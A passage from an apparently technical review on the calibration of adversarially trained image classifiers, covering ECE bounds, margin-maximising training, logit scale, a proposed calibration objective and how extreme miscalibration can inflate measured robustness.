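An accurate, overconfident network can't have an ECE of 0.67. If a network with 95% accuracy is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is at most its error rate, 0.05. If only its mean confidence is above its accuracy, the underconfident bins can't contribute more than the overconfident ones, so the ECE is at most 0.10. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have an average accuracy of about 92%, which gives average limits of 0.08 and 0.16. The ordinary network of Croce and colleagues has an ECE of 0.037, which is below its error rate of 0.052 and so within both limits.

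The ordinary networks could have an ECE of 0.67 if they were severely underconfident, which would require a mean confidence of 0.40 or lower. Heavy weight decay might lower their confidence, but Grabinski and colleagues describe the ordinary networks as highly confident in both their right and wrong predictions.

The paper's formula suggests another possibility. It raises the gap between confidence and accuracy to a power p, averages the result and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the usual ECE. Larger values of p give more weight to large gaps, and as p tends to infinity the result approaches the largest gap in any bin. Grabinski and colleagues don't state which p they used. With p = 2, the average for networks with these accuracies could not exceed 0.28 if they were overconfident in every bin, or 0.40 if they were overconfident only on average. The largest gap could well be 0.67,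 because a bin with very few predictions can have almost any accuracy.

They may also have mistakenly plotted and averaged confidence on errors instead of ECE. In the workshop version, the chart labelled "overconfidence" for CIFAR-10 has the same axis ranges as the chart labelled ECE, and the text describes the ECE chart as showing a decrease in over-confidence. The reported figure for the ordinary networks also rises only from 0.67 to 0.68 under PGD. The attack cuts their accuracy to 18% or less, according to the colour scale of one plot, so the standard ECE of a confident network should rise steeply. Confidence on errors could stay that stable because it doesn't depend directly on the number of errors.

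This explanation fits the robust networks less well. Their average of 0.19 would be surprisingly low for confidence on errors, since confidence over ten classes is never below 0.1. The 0.19 is close to the average ECE of 21% that Croce and colleagues measured, so it may well be a standard ECE. The source of the error is unclear, but 0.67 is not evidence that adversarial training improves calibration on clean images. Comparing 4% with 21% gives better evidence, although the 4% comes from a single ordinary network.

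On CIFAR-100, the averages of 0.31 and 0.30 are practically the same, given standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.17. According to the caption, robust networks have a significantly lower ECE on all samples, but under PGD their average is slightly higher. Grabinski and colleagues consider the ECE meaningless for ordinary networks under PGD, because almost all of the networks' predictions are wrong. In the workshop paper, they concluded that adversarial training provides better calibrated models. In the later version, they claim only that these models are less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

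### Ranking predictions by confidence

A user who only wants to know which predictions to distrust needs confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Grabinski and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On clean CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary 18-layer network had an AUC of 0.896, and a robust one by Rebuffi and colleagues had 0.852. With the WideResNet-28-10 architecture, an ordinary network had 0.933, and a robust one by Carmon and colleagues had 0.885. The robust networks were therefore somewhat worse at separating right from wrong answers, and raising their overall confidence would not necessarily fix this.

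The network by Dai and colleagues had an AUC of 0.897, slightly better than the other robust WideResNet-28-10, and an 18-layer robust network with the modified downsampling had 0.890. Both gains are small, and each comes from a single comparison. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) link poor ranking to worse decisions about which predictions to accept, and propose a form of adversarial training that models uncertainty explicitly. They study the trade-off between robustness and uncertainty in general and do not examine the effect of margin-maximising training.

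### Calibration on attacked and corrupted images

A network that is underconfident on clean images can be overconfident under attack. The 49 robust CIFAR-10 networks average 86.9% accuracy on clean images and 56.7% under AutoAttack, a drop of 30 points. If a network's mean confidence is 20 points below its clean accuracy, and an attack lowers its accuracy by 30 points without changing its confidence, it becomes overconfident by 10 points. The average ECE of the robust networks rises from 0.19 to 0.27 under PGD, but ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so this doesn't show that they became overconfident.

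The MMA network would be in a worse position, because it is already overconfident on clean images and AutoAttack lowers its accuracy by 43 points. Its mean confidence would have to fall by more than 43 points to remove the overconfidence. Croce and colleagues did not measure calibration under attack, so the comparison between MMA and the norm-bounded networks holds only for clean images.

Grabinski and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 pairs on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, at the second-highest of five severity levels. Robust networks were again less confident when they were wrong, and generally better at separating right from wrong answers. They did worse than ordinary networks on corruptions that change the image's colours, such as fog or altered brightness, contrast or saturation.

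Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, found that norm-bounded training with a suitable radius improves both accuracy and calibration on corrupted images. Networks trained this way could still be underconfident on clean images. If corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence, it would bring an underconfident network closer to calibration but worsen the calibration of a margin-trained network that is already overconfident on clean images. Neither Croce and colleagues nor Grabinski and colleagues report separate calibration results for MMA on corrupted images.

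## The argument that maximising margins causes overconfidence

Croce and colleagues found three margin-trained networks to be overconfident but did not test why. One possible explanation has four steps:

1. The input margin does not depend on the scale of the logits, so an objective that enlarges the margin does nothing to limit confidence.
2. MMA training also minimises cross-entropy, which keeps increasing the scale once the network classifies every training image correctly.
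3. Norm-bounded training restrains the scale, because many of its perturbed images are confident errors with a high loss. MMA training places its perturbed images on the boundary, where confident errors cannot occur.
4. An MMA network therefore has large logits, and is highly confident even on the test images it gets wrong.

The first step is true by definition for the exact input margin. The second is a theorem about linear models, and experiments show similar behaviour in a deep network. The third follows from how the two algorithms choose their perturbed images, and the fourth is an inference. Ding and colleagues do not report logits or confidence, so the explanation remains untested for their networks.

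### The scale of the logits on the soft boundary

Multiplying all logits by a constant leaves the exact input margin unchanged. But MMA training lowers the cross-entropy on the soft boundary, where the true class has a probability of one half, and with more than two classes this loss does depend on the scale. Let s be a common factor on all logits, and let q be the shares in which the other classes divide the remaining half. At s = 1, differentiating the cross-entropy gives

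dL/ds = −H(q) / 2

where H(q) is the entropy of those shares. If one rival has the whole remaining half, H is zero and a small change of scale makes no difference. If two rivals have a quarter each, H is ln 2, or 0.69, and making all logits 1% larger lowers the loss by about 0.0035. With nine equal rivals the reduction is 0.011. Larger logits help in these cases because the true class has the highest logit on this part of the soft boundary, so a larger scale raises its probability above one half.

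The boundary term in MMA training therefore either has no effect on the logit scale or pushes it up. The upward push usually weakens as the logits grow, because one rival class then has most of the remaining probability.

### Cross-entropy on separable data

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that the logits grow without limit in a linear classifier trained on separable data without weight decay. Because the data are separable, some weight vector w* classifies every training example correctly. Moving the weights in the direction of w* raises the logit margin of every example and lowers its loss, whatever the current weights are. The gradient is therefore never zero at finite weights, and gradient descent with small enough steps drives the loss towards zero while the weights grow without limit.

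They also show which way the weights grow. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ · ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the solution of the hard-margin SVM, scaled so that the nearest training examples have a score of 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The SVM solution appears because the loss shrinks exponentially with the logit margin. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary account for almost all the remaining loss, and they alone determine the direction. Ten times as many steps add about 2.3 to the logit margin of these examples and cut the training loss to about a tenth.

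Ordinary training of a linear model thus maximises the smallest input margin as a by-product. The logits grow because the cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights, not because the margin is large. The hard-margin SVM reaches the same boundary with finite weights. If someone treated its scores as logits, the nearest examples would have a probability of only 0.73. A classifier can therefore maximise its margin without extreme scores. The exact probability depends on the convention of giving the nearest examples a score of 1, so it doesn't show that SVMs are underconfident.

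Soudry and colleagues extend the proof to several classes. For deep networks, they prove it only when training changes a single layer, the network's units stop switching on and off, and the training loss goes to zero. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation and followed it for 4,000 passes through the data:

| Passes | Size of last layer's weights | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss |
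|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The validation loss more than doubled although the network made fewer errors. For a linear classifier, the proof implies that validation loss will grow if the SVM solution misclassifies even one validation example, because the loss on that example grows at least as fast as ln t. If all of the network's validation loss came from its errors, the average loss per error would have risen from about 4 to 13. Soudry and colleagues did not measure calibration, but a loss this high means that the network, whose objective had no margin term, gave the true class almost no probability on many of its errors.

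Replacing the cross-entropy with a loss that reaches its minimum at finite logits turns overconfidence into underconfidence. Morosini and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to minimise the squared difference between the logits and fixed targets of 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A network that meets these targets exactly classifies every training image correctly, but with a confidence of only e / (e + 9), or 0.23. The trained networks were severely underconfident. Separable data therefore lead to very large logits only when the loss keeps decreasing as they grow.

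MMA training does use such a loss. The logits of the published networks could have become large, but two training choices kept them from growing without limit. Ding and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with a weight decay of 0.0002, and this penalty on the size of the weights gives the objective a minimum at finite weights even on separable data. They also stopped after 50,000 steps, or about 140 passes through the data, and kept the version of each network with the largest average margin on held-out images.

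A more serious problem is that the networks may not have separated their training data. In the l2 network MMA-3.0, about a fifth of the training images that Ding and colleagues tracked ended with almost no margin, and the network probably misclassified most of them. If so, the theorem's main condition fails, because larger logits would have raised the loss on these images. Ding and colleagues give no such figure for the l-infinity network that Croce and colleagues tested.

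### Confident errors among the training inputs

With two classes, the effect of larger logits on the cross-entropy depends only on the logit margin of the input. The last column shows how much the loss changes when all logits become 1% larger:

| Logit margin | Probability of true class | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.0007 |
| +1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | −0.0027 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0 |
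| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | +0.0073 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | +0.0393 |

One error with a logit margin of −4 offsets about 55 correct answers with a margin of +4. A few confident errors can therefore keep the logits small.

Norm-bounded training produces confident errors from images that the network classifies correctly without an attack. With the PGD-8 network, for example, attacks changed a correct prediction to a wrong one on almost 39% of the test images. The share on training images may be smaller, particularly after long training. When an attack does change a correct prediction, nothing prevents PGD from finding a loss of 4 or more.

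In MMA training, an image of this kind contributes two versions. One is unaltered, and larger logits normally reduce the loss on it. The other is perturbed to lie on the soft boundary, where the loss is ln 2 (about 0.69). An image whose margin exceeds d_max contributes only its unaltered version. If the bisection finds the soft boundary accurately, none of the perturbed images is a confident error.

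The algorithms do differ in this way, but MMA training still includes confident errors of another kind. It trains on misclassified images without altering them, and gives each one three times the weight of a correctly classified image. The more misclassified images there are, the less the network can increase its logits.

The third overconfident network, the l2 network by Rony and colleagues, partly fits the same pattern. Its training uses the shortest perturbation that an attack finds, so most of its perturbed images should also be close to the boundary. According to Ding and colleagues, the training uses the clean image when the attack fails, limits the length of the perturbation and has its own settings. The network's architecture, WideResNet-28-10, is wider than that of the MMA networks, so their narrowness is less likely to explain the overconfidence. Perturbed images near the boundary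 are a plausible common cause, but comparing these networks doesn't isolate their effect.

### MMA training on the two Gaussians

In the earlier example, two overlapping Gaussian classes are centred at +1.5 and −1.5, and the model's logit is w·x. The decision boundary is at x = 0 for every positive slope w, so every MMA boundary point has a logit of zero and a loss of ln 2. The boundary term therefore has no influence on w, and only the losses on unaltered inputs determine w.

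If all unaltered inputs had equal weight, the slope would be the calibrated value of 3. With the threefold weight on misclassified inputs, minimising the expected loss numerically gives a slope of about 1.9, close to the slope of 2 that norm-bounded training produces with an ε of 0.5. The MMA model's mean confidence is 0.889 and its accuracy is 0.933, so it is underconfident by about 0.045. In this example, MMA training has the opposite effect to the one that Croce and colleagues observed.

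The result changes if the training set is small enough for the classes to be separated by chance. With 20 examples, the probability that all of them are on the correct side of zero is 0.933 to the power of 20, or about 25%. When that happens, no errors limit the slope, and MMA training increases it indefinitely, as ordinary training does. The confidence approaches 1 on every input while the accuracy stays at 0.933, so the model's overconfidence approaches 0.067. In norm-bounded training with an ε of 0.5, the slope grows indefinitely only if all 20 examples are on the correct side and more than 0.5 away from the boundary, which has a probability of about 3%.

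Both methods can thus produce an overconfident model, but norm-bounded training does so only when there is a wider gap between the classes in the training data. This requirement is a better reason to expect the methods to differ than the claim that a margin objective does not fix the scale.

Having ten classes instead of two could also raise confidence, because the soft boundary then favours larger logits. As an example, assume that a network classifies 80% of its training images correctly and that every unaltered image has one serious rival class, with a logit margin of +m when the network is right and −m when it is wrong. Assume also that no margin has reached d_max. Without any effect from the boundary points, the MMA weights favour a confidence of 0.57. If two rivals share the remaining half of the probability equally at every boundary point, the favoured confidence rises to 0.83, and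 the network would go from heavily underconfident on its training images to slightly overconfident.

These numbers come from invented logits, and a real network can change much more than the logits' common scale. Still, an MMA network might become overconfident in this way without memorising its training data. Checking this would require measuring how the classes divide the remaining probability at the boundary points of a real MMA network.

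### Separable data in norm-bounded training

*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for linear classifiers, norm-bounded training limits the weights only when ε is large enough. The proof uses an exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy at large logit margins. Let γ be the largest distance that a linear boundary can keep from all training examples while classifying them correctly.

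If ε is greater than γ, no boundary can classify every perturbed example correctly, and the training objective has a single minimum at finite weights. Training on unaltered examples with a penalty on the size of the weights gives the same solution. In this case, norm-bounded training directly limits the logits, which is consistent with the underconfidence of most robust networks.

If ε is less than γ, the perturbed examples remain separable, and the weights grow without limit, as they do in ordinary training. Li and colleagues show that norm-bounded training with l2 perturbations of this size also maximises the margin in the limit, and that its boundary approaches the maximum-margin one faster than in ordinary training. With a suitable choice of ε, the error in the boundary's direction after T steps is of the order of 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ln T for ordinary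 training.

Adversarial training can even raise confidence on unaltered inputs. Suppose the examples nearest the best boundary are at distance γ = 1 from it, and an attack can move them by up to ε = 0.5. The attack can then halve their logit margin. To reach a logit margin of 4 on the perturbed versions, the classifier needs a margin of 8 on the originals, which gives a probability of 0.9997. An ordinary classifier with the same training loss on those examples would have a margin of 4 on the originals and a probability of 0.982.

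No one can determine γ for a deep network in this way, but the training set may become separable at ε if the network has enough capacity and trains for long enough. The robust overfitting that Wu, Wang and Chen observed suggests that this is happening. A network that has begun to memorise perturbed training images makes fewer confident errors on them, so the loss penalises large logits less. Its confidence should then rise even as its robustness on new images falls.

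The confidence of a norm-bounded network should therefore depend on when training stops, as well as on ε and weight decay. Most of the robust networks in the RobustBench library are underconfident, which suggests that few of them reached the point where the logits grow freely. A fair comparison with MMA training would have to record the calibration of both kinds of network throughout training. Comparing only the final networks could make a difference in training length look like an effect of the objective.

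### Overconfidence in logistic regression

Overconfidence does not require memorised training data either. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) studies logistic regression in a setting that should favour calibration. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and there are many more training examples than parameters. The labels come from a logistic model, so the fitted model has the right form, and the training data need not be separable.

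They prove that the learned classifier is nevertheless overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1. The excess confidence is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of training examples. The theorem applies in the limit where d and n both grow and their ratio stays fixed at a small value. If d stays fixed while n grows, the classical theory applies, and the classifier is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident at a given confidence level.

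The overconfidence arises partly because the learned weights point in a slightly wrong direction. Suppose the true and learned weight vectors both have length 2, but the angle between them is 26 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.9. For inputs with a learned logit of 2, the classifier reports a probability of 0.88. The true logits of these inputs average 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.87, and their average true probability is only about 0.83. It is lower than the reported probability because the average true logit is below 2, and because the logistic curve flattens out at high values, so logits above the average raise the probability less than logits below it reduce it. Learned weights that are too long would make the classifier even more overconfident.

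Bai and colleagues show that overconfidence is not inevitable by constructing another function for converting scores to probabilities, with a matching loss, for which the learned classifier is underconfident over part of the range. They also note that weight penalties generally reduce the calibration error as long as they shorten the learned weights without distorting their direction much.

Errors in estimating the weights should affect margin-trained and norm-bounded networks alike, so this result cannot by itself explain a difference between them. It does mean that an overconfident margin-trained network is weak evidence that the margin objective caused the overconfidence. The ordinary network in the comparison by Croce and colleagues was overconfident too.

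### A bound on calibration error

Morosini and colleagues make the most direct attempt to connect margins and calibration, in a paper from April 2026. Let m_ε be the lowest logit margin anywhere in the ball of radius ε around an input. For K classes, they prove that

ECE ≤ (K − 1) · E[ exp(−m_ε) ]

where E is the average over inputs and their true classes. The proof has four parts:

1. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The ECE is at most the average absolute difference between this number and the confidence, because averaging within bins can only cancel differences.
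2. The difference is at most 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the true class. For a right answer, the two are equal. For a wrong one, the difference is the confidence, which is part of the probability that the true class did not get.
3. No other class has more than exp(−m) times the probability of the true class, where m is the logit margin of the unaltered input. There are K − 1 other classes, so 1 − p(y) is at most (K − 1) · exp(−m).
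4. The lowest logit margin in the ball cannot exceed the one at its centre, so replacing m with m_ε leaves the bound the same or makes it larger.

The last part shows that the robust margin adds nothing to the guarantee, because the bound also holds with the logit margin of the unaltered input and is never looser in that form. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a robust network to be better calibrated than an ordinary one with the same logit margins on unaltered images.

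The bound does not constrain the ECE of a network as inaccurate as the MMA model. A misclassified image has a logit margin of zero or less, so its exp(−m_ε) is at least 1. The MMA model misclassifies 15.6% of the test images, which makes the average of exp(−m_ε) at least 0.156. With ten classes, K − 1 is 9, so the bound is at least 1.41, which is above the maximum possible ECE of 1.

With ten classes, this happens whenever the error rate is above 1/9, or 11.1%. Even at an error rate of 5%, the bound cannot fall below 0.45, far above the ECE of most networks. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can exceed 1. The bound also limits only the size of the calibration error, so even a tight version could not distinguish an overconfident network from an underconfident one.

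Their second theorem is more informative, but it applies only to a training set that the network classifies without error. If Q is the average of exp(−m) over the training images, the training ECE lies between Q/K and (K − 1)·Q. Because accuracy is 100%, any calibration error is underconfidence, and larger logit margins reduce it. On test images, the same large logits produce overconfidence if the network makes confident errors. A training method can therefore improve calibration on the training set while making it worse on new images.

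### Muon and large training margins

Morosini and colleagues also tracked calibration while training a small CIFAR-10 network with two hidden layers of 200 units. They compared the ECE with the sharpness of the loss, which measures how strongly the loss curves in its steepest direction as the parameters change. With every optimiser they tested, the two rose and fell together on training images, with average correlations between 0.63 and 0.92. On test images, the correlation was at least 0.96 for three of the optimisers but only 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon.

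Muon is an optimiser that rescales each update so that steep directions don't dominate it. With Muon, the training expected calibration error (ECE) fell to almost zero while the test ECE stayed high. Morosini and colleagues attribute this gap to unusually large training margins, which make the network overconfident on test images near the decision boundary.

Their explanation resembles the argument about MMA training, but it concerns logit margins. The networks in this experiment minimised ordinary cross-entropy, and nothing in that objective enlarged their input margins. The Muon experiment is therefore evidence that large logits on training images can accompany overconfidence on test images, but not that a larger distance to the boundary has the same effect.

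The evidence also looks less striking in a larger network. With a 20-layer residual network and ordinary cross-entropy, Muon had a test ECE of 0.065, compared with 0.061 for AdamW and 0.081 for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the highest of the four optimisers tested.

### CalMO

To improve calibration on test images, Morosini and colleagues propose an objective that they call CalMO (Calibration with Margin Objective):

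L(p(x), y) + λ_r · D( p(x), p(x_adv) ) + λ_s · ‖∇ₓ m(x)‖²

The first two terms have the same form as the TRADES loss, with the KL divergence as D and x_adv as the perturbed image. The third term penalises the slope of the logit margin at the unaltered image, which MMA training does not constrain.

They set λ_r to 0.5 and λ_s to 0.01 without tuning, and searched for perturbations with three PGD steps of 2/255, starting from the unaltered image. The nominal radius was 8/255, but three such steps can change a pixel value by at most 6/255, so the perturbations never reached the edge of the ball. The table gives test accuracy and ECE for the 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, including versions with only one of the added terms. SAM is an optimiser that looks for regions of low sharpness.

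| Optimiser | Cross-entropy | Slope penalty only | KL term only | CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2%, 0.081 | 80.8%, 0.053 | 78.2%, 0.062 | 80.1%, 0.056 |
| AdamW | 80.7%, 0.061 | 83.3%, 0.047 | 82.4%, 0.039 | 83.2%, 0.045 |
| Muon | 80.3%, 0.065 | 81.0%, 0.046 | 81.9%, 0.052 | 81.7%, 0.019 |
| SAM | 85.0%, 0.020 | 84.1%, 0.016 | 85.5%, 0.021 | 85.2%, 0.017 |

CalMO had a lower ECE than cross-entropy with every optimiser, although the difference for SAM was smaller than the variation between runs. The full objective was clearly better than both of its terms alone only with Muon. With each of the other three optimisers, one of the terms alone had a slightly lower ECE. Focal loss, an existing method that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, did better than CalMO with SGD (0.029) and AdamW (0.042), slightly worse with Muon (0.025) and much worse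 with SAM (0.089).

Some of the improvement may come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so higher accuracy lowers the ECE even when confidence stays the same. With SGD, CalMO raised accuracy by 4.9 points and lowered the ECE by 2.5 points, so mean confidence would have risen. With Muon, it raised accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered the ECE by 4.6 points, so mean confidence would have fallen by about 3.2 points. Muon is therefore the only case where the figures suggest a substantial fall in confidence.

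With Muon, CalMO raised the training ECE from 0.003 to 0.008 and lowered the test ECE from 0.065 to 0.019. The network made almost no errors on the training images, so the higher training ECE means that CalMO made it slightly less confident on those images. This result also supports the claim that very large logits on training images contribute to overconfidence. It does not show whether MMA training produces such logits, because Morosini and colleagues did not train a network to maximise its input margins.

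## How miscalibration can make a model look more robust than it is

Very large logits can cause the attacks used to measure robustness to miss adversarial perturbations. Rescaling the logits does not change the exact robust accuracy, but robust accuracy is usually measured with an attack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy, which depends on the scale. A badly miscalibrated network can therefore score higher than an equally robust network with moderate logits.

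### When the gradient vanishes

For an image x with true class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixel values is

∇L = −(1 − p(y)) · ∇z(y) + Σ p(j) · ∇z(j), with the sum running over all classes j other than y

An attack that follows this gradient lowers the true class's logit through the first term and raises the other logits through the sum. As the probability of the true class approaches 1, all the factors multiplying the logit gradients approach zero. In exact arithmetic this would not stop l-infinity PGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But computers usually work in single precision, which rounds probabilities within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 to exactly 1, and numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero.

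The table shows what happens to the earlier picture of a cat, with logits for cat, dog and frog, when someone multiplies them by 20 and by 200:

| Logits | 1 − p(cat), exact | 1 − p(cat), single precision | p(dog), single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.245 |
| 40, 20, 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 400, 200, 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the attack is no longer directed at lowering the cat's logit, only at raising the others. In the third row, the gradient is exactly zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

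Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019), by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much stronger. Atzmon and colleagues had already found the weakness while revising their paper, when their networks resisted PGD on the cross-entropy but not PGD on the logit margin. They added the second attack to their evaluation.

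### When the logits are too small

Even without any rounding, an attack that maximises cross-entropy can also favour a perturbation that leaves the prediction correct over one that causes an error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares two outputs for a perturbed image. In the first, all classes have nearly equal probabilities and the true class is slightly ahead. In the second, the true class has just under half the probability and one other class has just over half. Only the second is an error, but with many classes the first has the higher loss.

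Suppose an attacker can reach two outputs of a ten-class model. The first is correct, giving the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, for a loss of 2.21. The second is a misclassification, giving the true class 0.49 and one rival 0.51, for a loss of 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first output and misses the error. If the attacker multiplies the logits by 20, the losses become 0.79 and 1.17, and the attack selects the second. So an attacker may need to scale the logits down for one network and up for another.

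### Losses that ignore the scale

To remove this dependence, Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss, which AutoAttack uses:

DLR = − [ z(y) − max z(j) ] / [ z(first) − z(third) ]

The numerator is the logit margin, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat, the loss is −(2 − 1) / (2 − 0) = −0.5 in every row of the table, because the numerator and denominator share a common factor that cancels. The loss becomes positive once another class has a larger logit than the true class.

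Carlini and Wagner's older alternative is the logit margin with its sign reversed. It avoids the softmax but still grows with the logits, so an extreme scale could in principle cause problems. Croce and Hein ran PGD with an automatic step size on 43 l-infinity networks, using each loss in turn. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit margin and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, the logit margin did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.

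AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which aims to raise the logit of one wrong class at a time above that of the true class. It also keeps a cross-entropy attack, partly because lowering confidence in the true class helps against networks with random components.

An attack loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits can still be unreliable. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes networks in which one logit has a much steeper gradient than the one it is compared with, so an attack on the margin between them follows the steeper gradient in a direction where the prediction stays correct. Multiplying both logits by a constant doesn't change this imbalance.

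### Miscalibrated language classifiers

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) deliberately miscalibrated language models to make them look more robust. Their main experiment used DeBERTa, a pretrained language network, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attacks change words or characters in a review and use the network's output to measure the effect. The researchers made two versions of the network by dividing its final logits by extreme temperatures. One had a mean confidence of 99.98% and the other 50.00007%, just above the 50% minimum for two classes. Both versions predict the same class as the original for every review.

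They then let the attacker correct the temperature. The attacker searches for adversarial examples on a rescaled copy of the network and uses them against the unmodified version. The simpler method is ordinary temperature scaling on held-out reviews. In the other, the attacker looks for the temperature at which one of the attacks, DeepWordBug, does the most damage. The table gives accuracy under three attacks:

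| Network | Attacker's temperature | Textfooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Overconfident | unchanged | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Overconfident | calibrated | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |
| Underconfident | unchanged | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |
| Underconfident | calibrated | 21.89% | 27.58% | 31.52% |
| Underconfident | most damaging | 17.82% | 20.86% | 21.98% |

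The overconfident version looked about three times as robust as the original, and calibration removed nearly all the difference. Raina and colleagues explain that when confidence hardly varies between inputs, an attack gets almost no signal about which changes to the input help.

Calibration failed on the underconfident version. Raina and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has trouble finding a temperature confined between 0 and 1. If they are right, the fault lies in the search rather than in calibration itself, since both versions come from the same network and would become the same model if each were given its best temperature.

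The effect occurs only with extreme confidence. The original network was overconfident by about 8 points, with a mean confidence of 97.08% and an accuracy of 88.96%. Yet its accuracy under attack was almost the same as the calibrated version's, so this ordinary amount of overconfidence did not make it look more robust than it was.

Training can produce extreme confidence by accident. Training with Danskin Descent Direction gave a mean confidence of 99.97%, and accuracy under the Textfooler attack fell from 56.54% to 18.36% after calibration. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that normalises gradients during training. Adding the same step to PGD training raised mean confidence from 97.56% to 99.96%. An implementation detail can therefore affect confidence more than the training objective does.

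Raina and colleagues recommend temperature scaling in every robustness evaluation, with ordinary calibration as the minimum because it takes little computation. They also found a real benefit from training at a high temperature, which can move the decision boundary. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy after calibration rose from 18.79% to 26.83% under the Textfooler attack, while clean accuracy fell by one percentage point.

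### MMA training under AutoAttack

For the l-infinity network MMA-32, Ding and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 47.18% at 8/255. AutoAttack lowered it to 41.44%. Since the network is overconfident, vanishing gradients are an obvious suspect, but the results of the individual attacks point elsewhere. In the table, the cross-entropy and untargeted DLR attacks each had five random starts:

| Network | Cross-entropy | DLR, untargeted | DLR, targeted | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
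|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78.94% | 44.50% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| MMA-32 | 49.36% | 50.26% | 41.74% | 55.53% | 41.44% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.56% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 55.08% | 54.04% | 53.10% | 59.43% | 53.08% |

The network by Atzmon and colleagues is an example of vanishing gradients. Its robust accuracy falls by 34 points when the attack switches to a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also does far better than the cross-entropy attack. On MMA-32, neither attack beats cross-entropy. The large drop comes from targeting, which lowers robust accuracy by another 8.5 points with the same kind of scale-independent loss. The targeted attack makes nine runs instead of five, but the extra runs probably explain little of this, because going from one run to five lowered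 the cross-entropy result by less than a point. More likely, untargeted attacks often pursue the wrong rival class.

The other overconfident margin-trained networks lost little robust accuracy. The l2 version of MMA went from 66.18% to 66.09%, and the l2 network by Rony and colleagues from 67.6% to 66.44%. An l-infinity network by Shafahi and colleagues, trained with a less compute-intensive form of norm-bounded training, lost 4.72 points, almost as much as MMA-32. There is no evidence that overconfidence caused MMA-32's drop, and these comparisons suggest it was not the main cause. A direct test would divide MMA-32's logits by a range of constants and repeat the cross-entropy attack.

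Whether TRADES held up better depends on the starting figure. Croce and Hein list a published robust accuracy of 56.43%, which AutoAttack lowered by 3.35 points. Ding and colleagues had measured 52.92% with their own attacks at almost the same radius, and the AutoAttack result barely differs from that figure. TRADES led their own network, MMA-32, by 5.7 points in their test and by 11.6 points under AutoAttack. Their attacks were therefore about as strong as AutoAttack on TRADES but clearly weaker on MMA-32.

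Ding and colleagues saw a flat loss surface when they trained without the added clean loss, but this is not evidence of overconfidence. They plotted logit margins, so saturated probabilities cannot explain the flatness. Croce and Hein also tested a different network, which was trained with the clean loss.

To check for misleading gradients, Ding and colleagues ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. On the first 100 test images, SPSA found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed for any of the l-infinity MMA networks. A drop like the later one would affect about six of those 100 images, so SPSA had few chances to find a problem. An untargeted search could also have missed the same errors as PGD.

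### Geometry-aware reweighting

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) also uses distances to the boundary, but it lost more robust accuracy under re-evaluation, and here the scale of the logits did matter. The method keeps the fixed radius of norm-bounded training but weights each example in the loss according to its estimated distance to the boundary. It estimates this distance by counting the PGD steps needed to change the prediction, and gives larger weights to examples that need fewer steps.

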